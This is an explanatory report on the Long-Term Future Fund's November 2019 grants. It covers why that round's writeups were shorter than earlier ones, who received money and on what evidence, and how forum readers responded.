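# The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2019 grants and their short writeups

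## What was the fund, and why did its November 2019 report say less than earlier ones?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and grants them to projects meant to improve the long-term future, chiefly by reducing catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics or dangerous artificial intelligence. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where money and time will do the most good. The fund is based on longtermism, the view that improving the prospects of future generations is a moral priority. In November 2019 it made 15 grants worth about $466,000. Many went to people trying to enter AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, briefly explained each grant in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups* (2020), which he posted on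 5 January 2020 to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

Donors gave to the LTFF through EA Funds, a platform that also hosted three sister funds. EA Funds was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in the US and the UK. A small team of volunteer fund managers picked the grants. Five people signed *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018): Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Habryka. Fallshaw stepped down in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, as CEA announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*. Zhu left early in 2020, according to the fund's September 2020 report. That leaves Wage, Toner, Zhu and Habryka as the four managers in November 2019.

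The managers kept applications in a shared spreadsheet, where each could enter a vote and a suggested sum, as one of them explained when answering the forum question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest?* They then sent their list to CEA. Sam Deere (2019), the project lead of EA Funds, described the next steps in a public update that December. CEA checked that each grant fell within the fund's scope, looked for large potential harms and confirmed that a charity could legally pay for the work. Its board of trustees then had to approve the payment.

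Donors to the LTFF leave the choice of grants entirely to its managers. They don't see the applications or the testimonials, which are private opinions of applicants that colleagues, clients and researchers give to the managers. They can read the payout report, a public list of one round's grants with an explanation, or writeup, for each. Deere urged prospective donors to read past reports and see whether they were comfortable with the risks. In the discussion under Deere's update, Habryka said he put so much work into writeups partly so that outsiders could check his reasoning and object to it, because managers who fund people they know could steer money to their friends.

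### How the reports compare

EA Funds' *April 2019: Long-Term Future Fund Grants and Recommendations* covered 21 grants in about 86,000 characters. The August 2019 report, under the same title, covered 13 grants in about 116,000 characters, and Habryka's November report covered 15 in about 17,500.

Long reports were new, though. Until mid-2018 Nick Beckstead managed the fund along with a sister fund, and some readers were unhappy with how little they heard. Evan Gaensbauer (2018) titled a forum post *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. In *July 2018: EA Meta Fund Grants*, Beckstead (2018) covered his last grants from both funds in a single text of about 2,700 characters and referred readers elsewhere for his opinions of the organisations. According to *EA Funds: An update from CEA*, he and CEA had agreed that he would hand over to managers who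 could "devote more substantial attention" to the work. The new team's first report, in November 2018, had a short paragraph for each of five grants.

| Round | Grants | Characters (approx.) | Characters per grant (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 7, from two funds | 2,700 | 400 |
| November 2018 | 5 | 5,400 | 1,100 |
| April 2019 | 21 | 86,000 | 4,100 |
| August 2019 | 13 | 116,000 | 8,900 |
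| November 2019 | 15 | 17,500 | 1,200 |

These counts are rough because they include headings and excerpts from applications as well as the managers' own words. Still, the November 2019 report was about as long per grant as the team's first one, and the long format had lasted two rounds.

The November 2019 writeups were as long as Beckstead's, but his grants had all gone to established organisations that donors could read about elsewhere. In November 2019, about two thirds of the money went to individuals, and for some of them the writeup may have been the only public account of why anyone thought they were worth funding. However, four of the fifteen grants were renewals, so readers could find fuller reasons for those in an earlier report.

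Most of the extra length in 2019 came from Habryka, who often wrote pages about a grant, while Toner, Wage and Zhu usually wrote a few short paragraphs. He thought that funders in effective altruism gave applicants too little feedback, and he set out to give his real reasons for each grant and his biggest doubts about it. He also explained his background models, the general beliefs about a field that he had reasoned from, so that readers could better understand his future decisions. His August writeup of a grant for a novel, for example, included a long comparison of what fiction and non-fiction each convey well. He admitted that some grants had arguments that were easier to defend in public, but he wanted to give the ones that had persuaded him. Ben Pace, who worked with him on the forum LessWrong, drafted some of the writeups, and Aaron Gertler helped edit them.

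The doubts were sometimes blunt. In April Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student, although he wrote that work like Turner's was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on what Habryka saw as the core problems of alignment. He backed the grant because he admired how Turner had gone about learning the field, and because researchers he trusted thought better of the work than he did. In August he guessed that the round was about 25% less cost-effective than the previous one, and he named three grants the fund might not have made if he had decided alone. Zhu disclosed friendships or shared housing with three of the people whose grants he wrote up.

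The November report contains little of this. Habryka conceded that the size of therapy's benefits was "highly disputed" and wrote that two grantees should look to other funders after this round. But he gave no estimate of the round as a whole and recorded no disagreement among the managers. He noted that some of the writeups reflected the team's consensus more than usual.

The three grants to the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research projects together, show the difference most clearly. In April 2019 Habryka wrote that he would want to engage a fair bit more with the organisers before recommending a renewal. In August he recommended one, while acknowledging that he had not had that conversation. He called it the grant he was most uncertain about, worried that participants got too little mentoring, and wrote that he would not fund another camp without spending significantly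 more time investigating. In November he funded another camp. His three-sentence writeup said that his earlier reasoning mostly still held, that he had contacted more past participants and heard quite positive things, and that he had come to think programmes of this kind were more important. This may well have been the investigation he had in mind, but a donor could not tell, because Habryka did not indicate how many people he had asked or whether his worry about mentoring had eased.

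Fuller writeups let readers see what had changed between one grant and the next, as with Metaculus, a forecasting website. In April 2019 Habryka recommended less than half of the $150,000 it had requested, and explained that he was concerned because nobody worked on it full time. In the fund's April 2020 report, he quoted that concern, wrote that as far as he knew the site now had a full-time champion, and supported a further grant.

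### The stated reasons

Habryka attributed the short report to a lack of time. He wrote that the fund had faced an unusual number of other commitments, including "internal restructuring, discussion of fund scope, and coordination of fundraising initiatives". He did not elaborate on any of them, but Deere's update from the same weeks allows some educated guesses.

EA Funds had the equivalent of about 1.3 full-time staff, and CEA was looking into whether to separate from it. CEA wanted to concentrate on building communities and hosting discussion, whereas EA Funds mainly raised money, and Deere thought both would probably do better apart. EA Funds would first become a separately managed organisation inside CEA, and perhaps much later its own legal entity. Deere thought the separation might happen in late 2020 or mid-2021. Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer announced it in December 2020 in *Giving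 What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA*.

Habryka may not have meant this, since Deere did not expect the separation to change the funds or their management much, and the LTFF's managers were considering a reorganisation of their own. Habryka wrote under Deere's update that they might split the LTFF in two. A high-risk fund would mainly support individuals and "high-context" grants, which are hard to judge without knowing the people or the field. A medium-risk fund would support organisations, along with individuals who had a track record. As far as he knew, the same managers would run both.

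The proposed split also bears on the fund's scope. The managers and CEA, which had the final say on grants, had disagreed about that scope not long before the November round. For the April 2019 round, the managers recommended $20,000 for a project to prevent burnout and raise productivity among people working on existential risks and in effective altruism. CEA did not approve it because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The applicant revised the request, and the managers recommended it again in the next round. According to a note that EA Funds attached to the April report, CEA declined this time because it saw the grant as outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor paid for the project instead. This disagreement is the most likely candidate for the "discussion of fund scope", but no one has confirmed it.

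Habryka believed that this one recommendation had motivated much of the talk of a split. He said nobody had told him that the project might do serious harm. Critics disliked that the fund appeared to be giving money to its friends. He concluded that when people called a grant risky, they mostly meant that it left room for abuse. He considered the fund's recent grant for making science more reproducible one of its riskiest bets, because any effect on the long-term future would be so indirect, but almost everyone he talked to called it one of the safest. The case for that grant was public, and it brought the managers no obvious benefit.

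A commenter objected that most donors care about the ordinary risk that a grant achieves little or nothing, and that the LTFF ran more of this risk than its sister funds. Deere defended the fund's existing risk labels as a reasonable simplification for newer donors, but said he would think about rewriting the explanation. If Habryka was even partly right, the short report came at a bad time, because detailed writeups were his main remedy for suspicion about grants to individuals, and eleven of the fifteen November grants went to individuals for their own work.

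We know least about the fundraising, though the time of year fits. By Deere's figures, December brings in about 35% of a year's donations, or four to five times as much as other months. In early December 2019, EA Funds rewrote the pages describing each fund to donors and was also running two donor lotteries, which give participants a chance to recommend how a large pot of money is spent. Neither Deere nor Habryka said how much of this work the LTFF's managers did.

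Longer writeups would have meant more work for fund managers who were already unpaid. Deere guessed that a typical four-person team put $2,000 to $4,000 worth of spare time into each recommendation, compared with about $750 in staff costs at CEA. For fifteen grants, that comes to $30,000 to $60,000 of donated time. One commenter suggested a paid secretariat that could, among other things, write up recommendations from the managers' rough notes. Deere replied that EA Funds had discussed the idea and that it would be a logical first step towards hiring full-time grantmakers. He did not think pay alone would produce more thorough reviews, because the managers lacked time more than money.

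Hostile comments on the April 2019 report are another possible reason for the November change, but no public statement found cites them as a cause. One commenter who admired the April report's openness warned that Habryka now had to defend 14 detailed writeups against uncharitable and sometimes rude comments, which was a strong disincentive to produce such reports again. Another feared that harsh attacks on each decision would make it harder to recruit good managers. These worries were sensible, since a short writeup gives critics less to attack. But Habryka said he was quite happy with how the April discussion had gone, and he again invited questions in the November report.

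### The promised longer version

Habryka planned to follow the short report "in a few weeks" with more detailed explanations, and he wrote that other managers might do the same. On 14 January 2020 a reader asked what would count as success for the fund's fiction grants, and said the answer could come then or in the longer version. Habryka replied that he really hoped to get to it, that other things had kept taking priority, and that he had set aside more time in February for writing about the fund.

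In the payout report that EA Funds published on 27 April 2020, Habryka wrote that he had hoped to have the longer writeups out by then, but that the pandemic had disrupted many of his plans. He had also decided to spend less time on the LTFF because he had become less excited about the value it could add at the margin. He put the chance of producing longer writeups "for either this round or next round" at about 40%. Read literally, that estimate covered the spring 2020 round and the one after it, but not November 2019. He then introduced his new, shorter writeups with the same sentence he had used in January.

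No expanded version of the November 2019 report has turned up. In May 2026, the fund's page for the round still had the short text, including the promise to expand it within weeks.

Habryka's declining interest in the fund probably explains more of the delay than the pandemic does. The pandemic can't explain all of it, since the few weeks had passed before it disrupted most people's work. The long writeups had depended on Habryka's willingness to write them as a volunteer, and when he cut back, no one else took them over for the November grants.

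### Reporting since 2020

The fund later returned to fuller reports and spread the work over more people. Five managers wrote up ten grants from the November 2020 round and one made outside the normal cycle, often including references, doubts and excerpts from applications. The fund also published a description of its grantmaking process and held a public question session. But the fund had heard that detailed reports might put off applicants who did not want strangers reading about them. Its managers already showed each writeup to the grantee before publication. They now also made their first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000 to a doctoral student, and asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside the fund, to review it in place of the public.

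Public reports became optional in 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) mentioned the change in *July 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants*, a much-delayed report on 18 grants. Asya Bergal and Jonas Vollmer set out the terms that November in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. Asking for privacy would very rarely hurt the chances of an individual or new organisation, but might slightly hurt those of an established one. The policy protects private individuals who try something risky and fail, but it leaves donors knowing less, and at least one objected. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism, a commenter under the announcement asked whether the managers now understood why people hesitated to give to funds that did not disclose where the money went.

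The writeups became shorter still as the fund made more grants. It made 34 in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, according to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). At August 2019's average length per grant, 263 writeups would have come to about 2.3 million characters. The fund began summarizing most grants in one sentence and kept longer explanations for the larger or more interesting ones. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues covered 327 grants in their report on January 2022 to April 2023, and 52 grantees, who had received $1.41 million in total, asked to be left out of the public reports. By September 2023 the fund's managers were also directing donors to a public database that lists each grant's recipient and amount, with a short description of the project.

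## Who received money, how much, and on what evidence?

The 15 grants ranged from $10,000 to $62,000, with a median of $30,000. Eleven went to individuals, and the other four went to a parliamentary group, a research institute, a training programme and a software company. In the April 2019 round, by contrast, three nonprofits received $250,000 of the $875,150 that EA Funds listed.

The table gives the amounts and the main evidence from Habryka's report. Two institutes come up repeatedly: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the mathematics of alignment.

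| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vojtěch Kovařík | $43,000 | A year of research visits to move into AI safety | Opinion of an FHI researcher |
| Tegan McCaslin | $40,000 | Research on AI forecasting and strategy | Testimonials, unpublished drafts, earlier grant |
| John Wentworth | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction | Public posts and researchers' comments on them, testimonials |
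| Daniel Demski | $30,000 | Research on the foundations of decision theory | Testimonials from MIRI, researchers' interest in his ideas |
| AI Safety Camp Toronto | $29,000 | Research projects for newcomers | Replies from past participants, earlier grants |
| Joe Collman | $10,000 | Training, and a study of AI safety via debate | Referrals, testimonials, trust in the project's adviser |
| Topos Institute | $50,000 | A summit for category theorists | A founder's academic record, researchers' use of the field |
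| Kyle Fish | $30,000 | A report on technical gaps in biosecurity | Feedback from biosecurity researchers, biotech experience |
| Jaspreet Pannu | $18,000 | Two papers on broad-spectrum antivirals | Testimonials from FHI colleagues |
| Sam Hilton | $62,000 | Staff for a UK parliamentary group on future generations | Engagement by members of Parliament |
| Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi | $40,000 | Subsidised therapy and coaching | Testimonials from clients |
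| Jason Crawford | $25,000 | Writing on the history of progress | Interest from people Habryka respected, another funder's grant |
| Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg | $20,000 | Fiction about effective altruism and rationality | Drafts, earlier grant |
| Roam Research | $20,000 | Note-taking software | Testimonials, growing use, earlier grant |
| Elizabeth Van Nostrand | $19,000 | Methods for learning unfamiliar fields | Public writing, research for clients |

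The grouping by field here is this report's own, because Habryka did not sort the grants that way. Direct AI safety work, the first six rows, received $182,000, or 39% of the $466,000 total. The Topos Institute's summit received $50,000 (11%), biosecurity $48,000 (10%) and UK policy $62,000 (13%). The remaining five grants came to $124,000 (27%).

The AI share depends on which grants count as AI safety. The founders of the Topos Institute were applying category theory to alignment, among other things, and including their summit would bring the share to 50%. Some of the therapist's clients and Roam's users may also have been alignment researchers.

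### The conflicting totals

The amounts in the table add up to $466,000, the figure at the top of Habryka's report on the EA Funds site. Further down, the same page has "Total distributed: $471,000". The difference probably comes from two grants, since the total would be $471,000 if Topos received $52,000 and Dixon-Luinenburg $23,000.

Habryka's forum post lists Topos at $52,000. It originally listed Dixon-Luinenburg at $23,000, but this was corrected after a reader pointed out that the writeup further down gave the amount as $20,000. The total was not updated, so the listed amounts now add up to $468,000, while the stated total is still $471,000.

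Dixon-Luinenburg's grant was therefore almost certainly $20,000, but it is unclear whether Topos received $50,000 or $52,000. EA Funds' *Grants Database*, a searchable list of 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025, is the natural place to check. The extra $2,000 would change each field's share by less than one percentage point.

### What the alignment researchers proposed

Wentworth's project was a theory of abstraction for embedded agency. Textbook models of decision-making usually place the agent outside its world, like a chess player who can see the whole board and can't be changed by anything on it. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It is much smaller than that world, so it has to work with summaries rather than a complete model.

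A theory of abstraction would explain which summaries work and why. For example, an engineer can predict how hard a gas will push on a piston from its pressure, without tracking molecules, because almost none of the molecular detail matters at that scale. The theory matters for alignment because people state their goals using summaries such as "health" or "a tree", and a machine that divided up the world differently might misinterpret those goals. Wentworth planned to try the theory on real systems to get quick feedback on whether it worked.

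Demski's project was more mathematical. Decision theorists often describe a rational agent by its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome, and its prior, which gives the probability of each possible world before the agent sees any evidence. Demski was working with others on a paper that would derive both from weaker assumptions. The paper grew out of discussions at MIRI's 2018 summer programme for aspiring researchers.

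The argument assumes an agent that would have preferences among its actions if it knew which world it was in. Within each world, Demski applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are conditions on preferences between gambles. One of them rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent that meets all the conditions behaves as if it assigned a utility to each outcome and maximised its average utility. This gives a utility *u*(*a*, *w*) for each action *a* in each world *w*.

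The agent does not know which world it is in, so the next step compares actions across worlds. One action is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. A result called the Complete Class Theorem then supplies the prior. In a simple version, where the agent has finitely many options and may also choose between them at random, any option that allows no Pareto improvement maximises

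Σ *p*(*w*) *u*(*a*, *w*)

for some set of weights *p*(*w*) that are never negative and add up to 1. Those weights behave like probabilities, although nobody assumed any probabilities over worlds at the start.

Suppose the two possible worlds are rain and sun. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 in rain and 4 in sun, going without one is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sun, and wearing a heavy coat is worth 3 in both. A sensible agent never picks the coat, because the umbrella is better in both worlds. An agent that takes the umbrella rather than going without acts as if the chance of rain, *p*, were at least 1/2, since 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) is at least 10(1 − *p*) only when *p* is at least 1/2.

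The scale of the utilities within each world is arbitrary, which is a known difficulty. If we double all the values for rain, the same choice implies only that the chance of rain is at least one third. The agent's choices therefore fix the prior and the utilities only in combination. Demski hoped the theorem was strong enough that he could drop one or more of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still reach the same result, which would then apply to a wider range of agents.

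Collman received $10,000 for a solo project under the guidance of David Krueger, a machine learning researcher. The project was partly for learning and partly to explore AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The systems learn by trying to win. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so that a judge could supervise systems that know far more than the judge does. The main worry is that the judge might choose a false answer if it is more persuasive than a true but complicated one.

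Kovařík had a background in mathematics and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Debate is a game in this sense, as are many other situations in which AI systems compete or cooperate. Habryka did not tie the grant to any one problem. After an internship at FHI, Kovařík would spend a year visiting research organisations and trying out research directions, so the $43,000 was more like a fellowship than payment for a particular study.

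McCaslin had sent the fund drafts on two subjects. The first was how evolution, as a search for good designs, compares with the training of deep learning systems. Such comparisons may help forecasters, because evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. The second was forecasting technology ten or more years ahead. Habryka himself called both promising, whereas for Wentworth, Demski and Collman he mostly reported that other researchers thought well of the ideas or the person.

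### The projects outside AI safety

Category theory, the Topos Institute's subject, is a branch of mathematics that describes things by how they relate and combine rather than by what they are made of. The institute promised a meeting between category theorists and "human flourishing experts", but Habryka described it as an exchange with people working on technical problems around the long-term future. He wrote that alignment researchers had found parts of category theory quite useful, but gave no example.

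Both biosecurity grants were for written work. Pannu wanted to turn an internal FHI report into two peer-reviewed papers on broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses and so might help against an engineered one. Fish planned a guide for scientists and engineers that would survey the relevant technologies, the groups already at work and the gaps between them. Fish acknowledged in the application that nobody could probably trace a measurable fall in risk to the guide, and suggested counting career changes, new projects and funding instead.

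Hilton's grant, the largest, paid for staff and other costs of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British legislators from different parties. Hilton had also received $60,000 in August for a different project, on behalf of a team that helps civil servants find high-impact work.

Crawford's grant differs from the others because it was partly a hedge against the fund's main concern being mistaken. Habryka argued that the history of technology helps in thinking about catastrophic risk, since he expected most such risks to come from badly controlled technologies. But he added that Crawford's work would also be highly relevant if catastrophic risks turned out not to be the main issue and human flourishing through technological progress mattered more.

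Van Nostrand's project was about how a newcomer can quickly get oriented in a complicated field such as history. Its examples included the Scientific Revolution and the collapse of civilisations.

### How much of the evidence could outsiders check?

Habryka justified ten of the fifteen grants at least partly with private opinions of the applicant or project. These were the six AI safety grants and the grants to Fish, Pannu, Pourtahmaseb-Sasi and Roam Research, and they totaled $290,000, or 62% of the money.

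For at least four grants, he cited work or a record that was public. Readers could look up Wentworth's posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and see who had replied. They could also read Van Nostrand's and Crawford's writing, check the academic record of David Spivak, a co-founder of the Topos Institute, and judge Roam's software by using it.

Three of the writeups mention drafts. The fund received McCaslin's and Dixon-Luinenburg's privately, while the extract from Demski's application linked to a rough version of the paper. The four renewals also rest on the reasons for earlier grants. These counts overlap because Habryka often gave more than one kind of evidence. Hilton's writeup fits none of these categories well. The parliamentary group was public, but Habryka did not explain how he knew that many members had found its contributions valuable.

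Readers had little evidence for the grants to Kovařík, Pannu, Collman and Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, which totaled $111,000, beyond Habryka's word that other people had spoken well of them. That does not make the evidence bad, because someone entering a field has published little in it, and a supervisor who has watched that person for a summer may know more than any outsider could learn from a CV. Asking the supervisor also takes little effort, which matters when a grant is only $10,000 or $18,000.

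Even honest testimonials have weaknesses, because people tend to be kind about former colleagues and applicants usually choose whom the fund hears from. Habryka addressed the second problem in one case. He noted that Pourtahmaseb-Sasi's clients had written through an independent channel, so the therapist could not hold back bad reviews. But they were all current clients, which excluded anyone who had tried the sessions and left. Clients can also report whether they feel helped more reliably than they can judge whether their work has improved.

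For most of the other grants, Habryka did not say how many people he had asked or whether anyone had reservations. He also relied on a fairly small circle. FHI researchers vouched for Kovařík and Pannu, people at MIRI vouched for Demski, and Wentworth had pitched ideas at MIRI's summer programme. Habryka trusted Krueger largely because Krueger had worked with people at FHI and other organisations that Habryka trusted. If researchers in this circle all overlooked the same problem, asking more of them would not have revealed it.

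### The AI Safety Camp

The AI Safety Camp received three grants in 2019, worth $95,000 in total. The first was $25,000 for a camp near Madrid. EA Funds listed this grant in April under the name of Johannes Heidecke, an organiser. Small teams would work online for several weeks and then meet for nine days. Habryka had heard broadly good things from past participants, but he was not sure he had seen significant results from earlier camps. His main fear was conflict at a long residential event. Reviews from previous years suggested that conflict had already affected many participants.

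In August the camp received $41,000 for its next edition, which had 25 to 30 places. That is about $1,400 to $1,600 per participant, so the camp would not need to launch many research careers to be worth the money. The organisers credited past camps with two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts. Habryka was glad that every participant in the second camp had produced something. But as far as he could see, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it, and he thought such feedback was among the most important things for newcomers.

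The organisers were already changing the format so that experienced researchers would attend a first workshop where participants chose their topics, which made Habryka more optimistic. After he had signed off on the grant, he discovered that some of the feedback he had collected was about a different event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School, which shared organisers with the camp. He disclosed the mistake in an addendum to his writeup in EA Funds' August report and said he had even less information than he had thought.

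Twelve weeks later the fund paid $29,000 for a camp in Toronto. Habryka mentioned replies from past participants, which show that he did some of the further investigation he had called for in August and heard nothing bad enough to stop the grant. The new replies were useful after the August mix-up because they came from people who had attended.

But we cannot tell which camps those people had attended. The new format had been Habryka's main reason for optimism in August, and if the camp that introduced it had not yet finished, the replies could only have described the old one. The organisers had also planned a larger survey of past participants for late 2019, but Habryka mentioned no results from it. He also did not return to the question of whether participants' research was any good, which participants are not the best people to judge.

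In April and August, Habryka argued partly that Europe had few other opportunities for people who wanted to start working on alignment. That argument does not apply to Toronto, and although he carried over most of his earlier reasoning, he did not explain what replaced this part. The earlier writeups therefore support the grant less than his reference to them suggests. It may still have been a good grant, since $29,000 is little to spend on a programme that helps even a few people into the field.

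### The other renewals

McCaslin's renewal had a stronger basis than her original grant. In April the fund had given her $30,000, mainly so she could look for the right role after leaving AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Habryka had read only a little of her research at that point. He wrote in EA Funds' April report that if she applied again for solo work, he would want to spend much more time reading her research and talking with her about how she chose her questions. By November he had seen new drafts on two subjects and heard from people who had worked with her, but he did not mention how she chose her questions.

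Dixon-Luinenburg's August grant of $20,000 funded a three-month trial in which she would outline a novel, write several chapters and find out whether full-time writing suited her. Habryka had worried that she might lose motivation, or that the book might be engaging without helping readers understand the issues. He liked the short trial because she could change course if it went badly. The November grant, for the same amount, came shortly before the three months ended. Habryka found the drafts promising but did not discuss how the trial had gone in other respects. He advised her to seek independent funding after this round, when he hoped the book would be far enough along for outsiders to judge it.

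Roam Research had received $10,000 in August on the recommendation of Alex Zhu, a friend and former housemate of its chief executive. Zhu at first doubted that the software would ever have active users. By November, according to Habryka, many researchers were using it and seemed to benefit a lot. The fund gave Roam another $10,000, for a total of $20,000, but did not plan to recommend any more, mostly because Roam was well placed to raise money elsewhere.

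## How did readers respond?

Few readers commented on the November report, and those who did were mostly friendly. Habryka's post received a vote score of 46 and drew 11 comments. His April 2019 report scored 142 and drew 242 comments. The April report was about five times as long but had 22 times as many comments, so length explains only part of the difference.

The April report also gave readers more to object to. They argued over whether managers should vote on grants to their friends, and whether the fund should pay to print books that nobody had professionally edited. They disagreed about how to criticize grants, too. One commenter asked critics to name a rule that would have helped the managers avoid the mistake, partly to keep the criticism from getting personal. Habryka agreed but wanted people to post their gut reactions as well, because a sound criticism can be hard to turn into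 a policy. Another commenter thought people should hold such reactions back.

The best April comments corrected Habryka's reasoning. He had published his feedback on the EA Hotel, which provided cheap housing in Blackpool for people working on effective altruism projects. He worried, among other things, that the people behind it had been too eager for press coverage. The founder answered that The Economist had approached the hotel, a reporter from The Times had turned up at the door with a photographer, and the hotel had since declined about 20 requests. Habryka then wrote that he considered the point mostly false, though he still thought something had gone wrong. The November writeups contained few judgements of that kind, so readers had little to correct except the list of grants.

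The highest-scoring comment, from Tetraspace Grouping, pointed out two mistakes in the list of grants. The list gave the wrong amount for Dixon-Luinenburg and described Hilton's parliamentary project as writing fiction about existential risk. Aaron Gertler fixed both on the forum two days later, and also fixed Hilton's description on the EA Funds site.

Ben West, who oversaw EA Funds at CEA as Deere's manager, asked what would count as success for the fund's fiction grants, a question Habryka put off until the longer version. The question was fair, because the fund had now paid for the same novel twice.

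### Who should fund organisations?

Ozzie Gooen started the only long exchange, on 11 January 2020. He had worked on Guesstimate, a tool for making estimates, and had received $70,000 from the fund in April 2019. He congratulated Habryka on "another lengthy write up". He knew some of the grantees and preferred not to comment on individuals, but he was excited about the Topos Institute. He thought it could be quite valuable even if its founders only sent talented people towards problems that effective altruists care about.

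Gooen asked who had not received money. Very few of the grants went to large groups that the fund supported repeatedly, and the fund planned to stop funding his main example, Roam Research. He had thought of the LTFF as the place for donors who wanted to fund the most cost-effective long-term projects of any size. If it mostly funded very small ones, he wanted to know whether those were really more cost-effective, and who was supposed to fund small and medium-sized organisations.

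In a reply the same day, Habryka said that small projects were particularly underfunded at the margin, meaning that an extra dollar would do more good there. Two larger grantmakers, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, concentrated on organisations, so many of the remaining opportunities were small or at an early stage. He thought the LTFF should support a promising project until it had achieved enough for the larger funders to judge it easily, then hand it over to them. He made an exception for organisations with about two to six employees, which might stay too small for those funders to bother with. The LTFF could support these for longer, but he had not yet found any that excited him, except perhaps Topos.

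He also quoted Larks, who wrote an annual review of AI alignment research and charities. Larks had objected to the fund giving over a quarter of its money to major organisations, because many donors can assess an organisation that publicly asks for donations. Larks thought these donors gave to the LTFF because they couldn't find and assess strangers with research ideas, and so considered grants to organisations a mild "tax" on them.

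Suppose a donor gives $1,000 and the fund passes $290 to well-known organisations, roughly the share that three nonprofits received in April 2019. If the donor would have chosen the same organisations, they lose nothing. Otherwise, $290 has gone to organisations the managers preferred rather than ones the donor would have chosen. Habryka found this argument reasonably compelling, though it was not his main reason for favouring small projects.

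Gooen doubted that most donors were as willing as Larks to spend time comparing charities. He would have wanted a body like the LTFF to choose between organisations even if he were in Larks's position, because he would not have trusted himself to be unbiased. He thought other donors gave too little for the research to be worth their time. He suggested a separate fund for medium-sized groups as one possible solution, and acknowledged that what donors wanted was an empirical question.

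He also questioned whether the large funders were meeting organisations' funding needs. Their funding seemed sporadic to him, and they explained little to the groups they funded. Open Philanthropy generally gave at most half of an organisation's revenue, and it was often unclear who would provide the rest. He was close to about seven organisations of 3 to 40 people each, and around half seemed frustrated with the funding situation. He apologised for relying on anonymous anecdotes, which are weak evidence here because most charities would like more money, but Habryka offered no figures for his side either.

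Gooen also generally preferred paying an organisation to hire someone over paying that person to work alone, because an organisation can offer mentoring, resources and a reputation. A specialised group may also know better than a general fund whom to pick. He guessed that giving $40,000 to a group that makes small grants to community builders, or to one that trains charity founders, would do more than giving it directly to similar individuals.

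This argument applies less to Collman, who had an adviser, and Kovařík, who planned to spend the year visiting research organisations. Both could expect some of the guidance Gooen had in mind. Adam Gleave, who became a fund manager in 2020, took a position close to Gooen's. In the fund's September 2020 report, he wrote that he set a fairly high bar for independent research because he believed most people were more productive in a research organisation.

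Gooen conceded that funding individuals might still be the right choice if they were neglected enough, even if organisations were better. He could accept that argument up to some level of spending, and suggested that the fund might move to larger projects once it was spending $4 million a year. It was well below that in 2019, when the April and November rounds totalled about $1.3 million.

The two then discussed specific examples in private, and on 12 January Habryka posted a revised summary. The fund received few applications from medium-sized organisations, and he did not think these could compete with the smaller projects. He made an exception for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that the fund would probably have supported two rounds earlier if another funder had not funded it instead. He said he could not speak for the other managers on this. He and Gooen now agreed that medium-sized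 organisations were quite valuable.

Habryka's first answer had been about where other funders put their money, whereas this one was about who applied to the LTFF. Both can be true, but a lack of applications is weak evidence about need, because an organisation that looked at the November list could reasonably conclude that the fund was not for organisations and never apply. Habryka also wrote that the fund had supported a significant fraction of the medium-sized groups that did apply, including the AI Safety Camp and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. That is somewhat at odds with his view that such applications were uncompetitive.

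### Roam and the investors

Habryka did not want readers to take Roam as an example of his general view. The outside funding he had in mind for Roam was from venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and hope for large profits. A few days before the exchange, Roam's chief executive had emailed him that the company had completed its seed round, its first substantial sale of shares. The chief executive partly credited the financial security from the fund's grant.

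Habryka concluded that he had been right not to plan further grants, and he was, but it is harder to tell whether Roam needed the last one. If investors were ready to pay within weeks, they might have done so without the grant, and a founder writing to a funder has strong reason to be generous in crediting the funder.

Gooen was happy for Roam but uncomfortable with its relying on investor funding. His own work on Guesstimate had given him the sense that investors need a product to reach a very large market, and that the changes this requires can make the product worse for the small group of researchers it was meant to help. He thought Roam might be lucky enough to serve both groups, but he did not generally recommend that others try the same approach.

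### What the fund did next

Three months later, the fund made large grants to organisations after all. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report lists $100,000 for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, $100,000 for MIRI and $68,200 for Rethink Priorities. Together, these three received 49% of the money if the total is $552,900, the sum of the listed grants, or 55% if it is $488,350, the total given in the report.

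The Rethink Priorities grant matched what Habryka had said in January. Matt Wage, who explained the grant, thought the organisation probably couldn't expand its long-term future work without the money, and restricted the grant to research on nuclear weapons and AI arms control. His reasons for funding 80,000 Hours fit Gooen's account better. 80,000 Hours was one of the best-known organisations in effective altruism, but it had missed its fundraising target and seemed to be running out of plausible funders.

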